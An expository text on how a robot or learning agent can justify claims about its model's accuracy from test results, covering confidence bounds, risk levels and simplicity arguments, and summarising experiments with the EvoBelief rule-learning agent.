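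Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* distinguishes this paradox from the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose but one has to win. The robot's situation would resemble the lottery if it knew that exactly 300 of its 6,000 untested entries were wrong. Each entry it found to be right would then make the others more likely to be wrong, just as each losing ticket improves the chances of the rest. If instead the errors are independent and the robot knows each entry's chance of being wrong, finding one entry right doesn't change the chance that the others are wrong.

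### Verdicts for the warehouse

Suppose the robot's builders tell it that the warehouse has 10,000 situations. It has met 7,000 of them and filled the other 3,000 blanks with guesses. Its fresh tests put the error rate e between 0.7 and 9.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The lowest overall accuracy consistent with this comes from the highest error rate and no correct guesses, and the highest accuracy from the lowest error rate and only correct guesses:

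lowest F = 0.70 × 0.907 = 0.635

highest F = 0.70 × 0.993 + 0.30 = 0.995

| Claim | Verdict | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right everywhere | Rejected | At least one failed test was a real failure |
| It is at least 60 percent accurate | Justified | Random, independent tests of a fixed table; reliable readings; no changes in the warehouse; equal weights; at most 10,000 situations |
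| It is at least 90 percent accurate | Undecided | The same, and nothing about how good the guesses are |
| It is at least 60 percent accurate, with no limit on the number of situations | Undecided | The same, without the limit |

The first verdict requires the fewest assumptions, but it still depends on the sensor's accuracy. If 5 percent of the test readings were wrong, a perfect table would also produce about 50 failures. The robot should therefore repeat some of the failed tests before it rejects the claim.

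The second verdict depends on the limit on size. The tests support at least 6,349 correct entries, which is 60 percent of about 10,580 situations. If a closed door hid another 600 situations, the robot could no longer justify the verdict. The robot must also have fixed the number of tests in advance. If it could have stopped at any point, the wider margin of 9.3 points would have put the lowest F at 0.5999, just short of 60 percent.

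More tests of the same 7,000 entries wouldn't settle the 90 percent claim, because F could still be anywhere from 0.665 to 0.965, depending on the unseen situations. If the agent left the entries for those situations blank and counted them as wrong, F would be at most 0.695, and the agent could reject the claim.

The robot could justify the 90 percent claim without any limit on size if it weighted situations by how often it visits them. Suppose it checks its model at 1,000 nearly independent moments on its ordinary rounds and counts a new situation as a failure. It predicts about 95.2 percent of its steps correctly, so it should get about 48 failures. Its accuracy weighted by visits is then at least 0.952 − 0.043, or about 0.909, with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies only while the robot keeps to its old rounds.

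Almost every large model contains an error, so the robot could have called its model false with near certainty before running any tests. The robot learns more from testing how accurate the model is, or whether a small part of it is right. Suppose the way to the robot's charging dock depends on 20 entries, each with an independent 2.5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is about 60 percent, so it is worth finding out whether they are, and 20 reliable tests will settle the question.

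### An agent that keeps "unscorable" as a result

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built an agent that records results of this kind as it explores. A language model proposes its actions and doesn't change during the experiments. The agent stores what it learns separately, as rules that each give the observable result expected from an action under certain conditions.

The agent makes a prediction before each action and checks it afterwards. In three of the four test environments, the language model labels the prediction a *match*, a *mismatch* or *unscorable*, and separate code determines whether the result counts as evidence about any rule. Before the agent runs an experiment on a rule, it specifies what would count for and against the rule. The experiment can support the rule, produce a counterexample or do neither. A result is inconclusive if the required condition was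 not in place or the outcome was missing or ambiguous.

In most environments, a new rule can't guide the agent until at least two episodes involving different objects support it. If an action succeeds because the agent followed the rule, that success doesn't count as independent support. This helps the agent avoid the circular checking in the fuel gauge example. Counterexamples can narrow, suspend or remove a rule.

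In one household task, EvoBelief had to cool a mug. It had already formed a rule about cooling objects from its experience with bread and confirmed it on lettuce. The rule required the agent to be standing at the open fridge, so it went there first and finished in ten decisions. A version that couldn't use learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and didn't finish within its limit of 50 decisions.

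Without a memory of past events, EvoBelief completed 66.4 percent of 134 household tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.1 percent with GPT-5.4. The version without learned rules completed 42.5 and 44.8 percent. In a set of grid worlds where the key that opened the door changed without notice halfway through, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6 percent of episodes on layouts not used in development, compared with 1.3 percent for the version without learned rules. With memory and GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 76.9 percent of the household tasks, while WorldEvolver, another learning agent, completed 72.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

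Across four sets of household runs, rules changed 1,115 of the agent's decisions. The predicted effect fully occurred in 907 cases, the environment rejected the action in 9, and the store classified the other 199 as inconclusive. In those 199 cases, the rule predicted that the agent would reach a container and see inside, but the container was closed. The success rate is 81 percent if we count these cases as failures and 99 percent if we count them as successes. A strict examiner might well count them as failures, because the agent did not see the contents as predicted.

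These decisions aren't a random sample of the domain. A separate test came closer to one by using 1,500 household transitions that the agent had not used to learn its rules. In that test, EvoBelief predicted the resulting state exactly in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent without learned rules.

An early version shows why a counterexample has to be reliable. The agent had to discover which nutrients make a seed grow. It found a correct rule, but discarded it after seeing nothing grow where the nutrients were right. The agent couldn't see whether there was a seed in the soil. This fault and two others kept it from completing any of six trials. The revised version counts a failure to grow as evidence only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. It completed 19 of 24 new trials.

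The benefit of requiring repeated support is less clear. In one comparison on the grid worlds, agents that could act on a rule after a single supporting case succeeded 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent for the full method. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and note that these worlds are deterministic. In a deterministic world, one reliable observation shows what happens in a given situation, so a second adds little. The researchers expect that domains involving chance will need statistical tests instead of a fixed number of supporting cases.

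### When a simple law covers the unseen cases

The 90 percent claim is undecided only because the robot assumes nothing about the 3,000 situations it has not met. If it assumes that its model is as accurate there as elsewhere, F equals 1 − e and lies between 0.907 and 0.993, so the claim is justified even without a limit on size. Someone who believes that simple laws govern the warehouse may find this assumption reasonable.

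EvoBelief's results in a simulated laboratory partly support this view. Each reactor works only when the agent tunes it to within 2 hertz of the right frequency, which depends on some property of a crystal. The agent measured crystals, fitted rival laws to the results, and tested the laws by predicting the frequency for a crystal it had not tried. In one trial it predicted 5,311.6 hertz, and the reactor started at 5,312. The agent confirmed a law this way in 18 of 24 trials and used the law to complete the task in 17 of those.

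But each law held only within its own trial. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent a law from other trials and didn't let it experiment, it could name the right property but never had the right numbers, and it completed none of ten trials. In five of the six trials where it experimented but confirmed no law, the relevant measurement contained random background radiation.

Genin and Kelly's reason for starting with the simpler law doesn't assume that the world is simple. Suppose the floor has been level so far, but the robot adopts the more complex hypothesis that the floor slopes somewhere ahead. The robot must eventually switch to "level", or it will never reach the truth if the floor is level everywhere. But it may switch just before it reaches a real slope, and then it has to return to the correct answer it gave up. A robot that starts with "level" changes its mind at most once, when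 it finds a slope.

This argument also avoids the problem with the invented word "flevel", because it depends on which observations are possible, not on how the robot describes them. However, it supports a policy for choosing hypotheses, not confidence in the hypothesis chosen. It also assumes that the robot will eventually reach any slope that exists, which won't happen if the robot always avoids the ramp.

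### When mistakes are costly

An agent seems to need stronger evidence for a claim when being wrong would have serious consequences. If so, whether a claim is justified depends partly on those consequences. In Genin and Kelly's framework, they can affect the choice of α, the acceptable chance of wrongly accepting a claim. They don't affect whether the claim is verifiable, because a verifiable claim must have a suitable method for every α.

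The choice of α changes some of the warehouse verdicts. The claim that F is at least 63 percent requires e to be at most 10 percent. If e were higher, the chance of seeing only 50 failures in 1,000 tests would be less than exp(−5), or about 0.7 percent, by Hoeffding's inequality. An owner who accepts a 1 percent risk can therefore rely on the claim, but one who accepts only 0.1 percent can't. For the 60 percent claim, the corresponding bound is about one in 31 million, so both owners can rely on it.

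The model's accuracy and the evidence are the same for both owners. The robot can report its results for several values of α and let each owner choose, so it doesn't have to know what is at stake.

The figure of one in 31 million also holds only if the tests were random and the readings reliable. The chance that one of these assumptions is wrong is surely greater than one in 31 million, and choosing a smaller α doesn't reduce it. When a mistake would do serious harm, the owner would do better to add a sensor that works differently.
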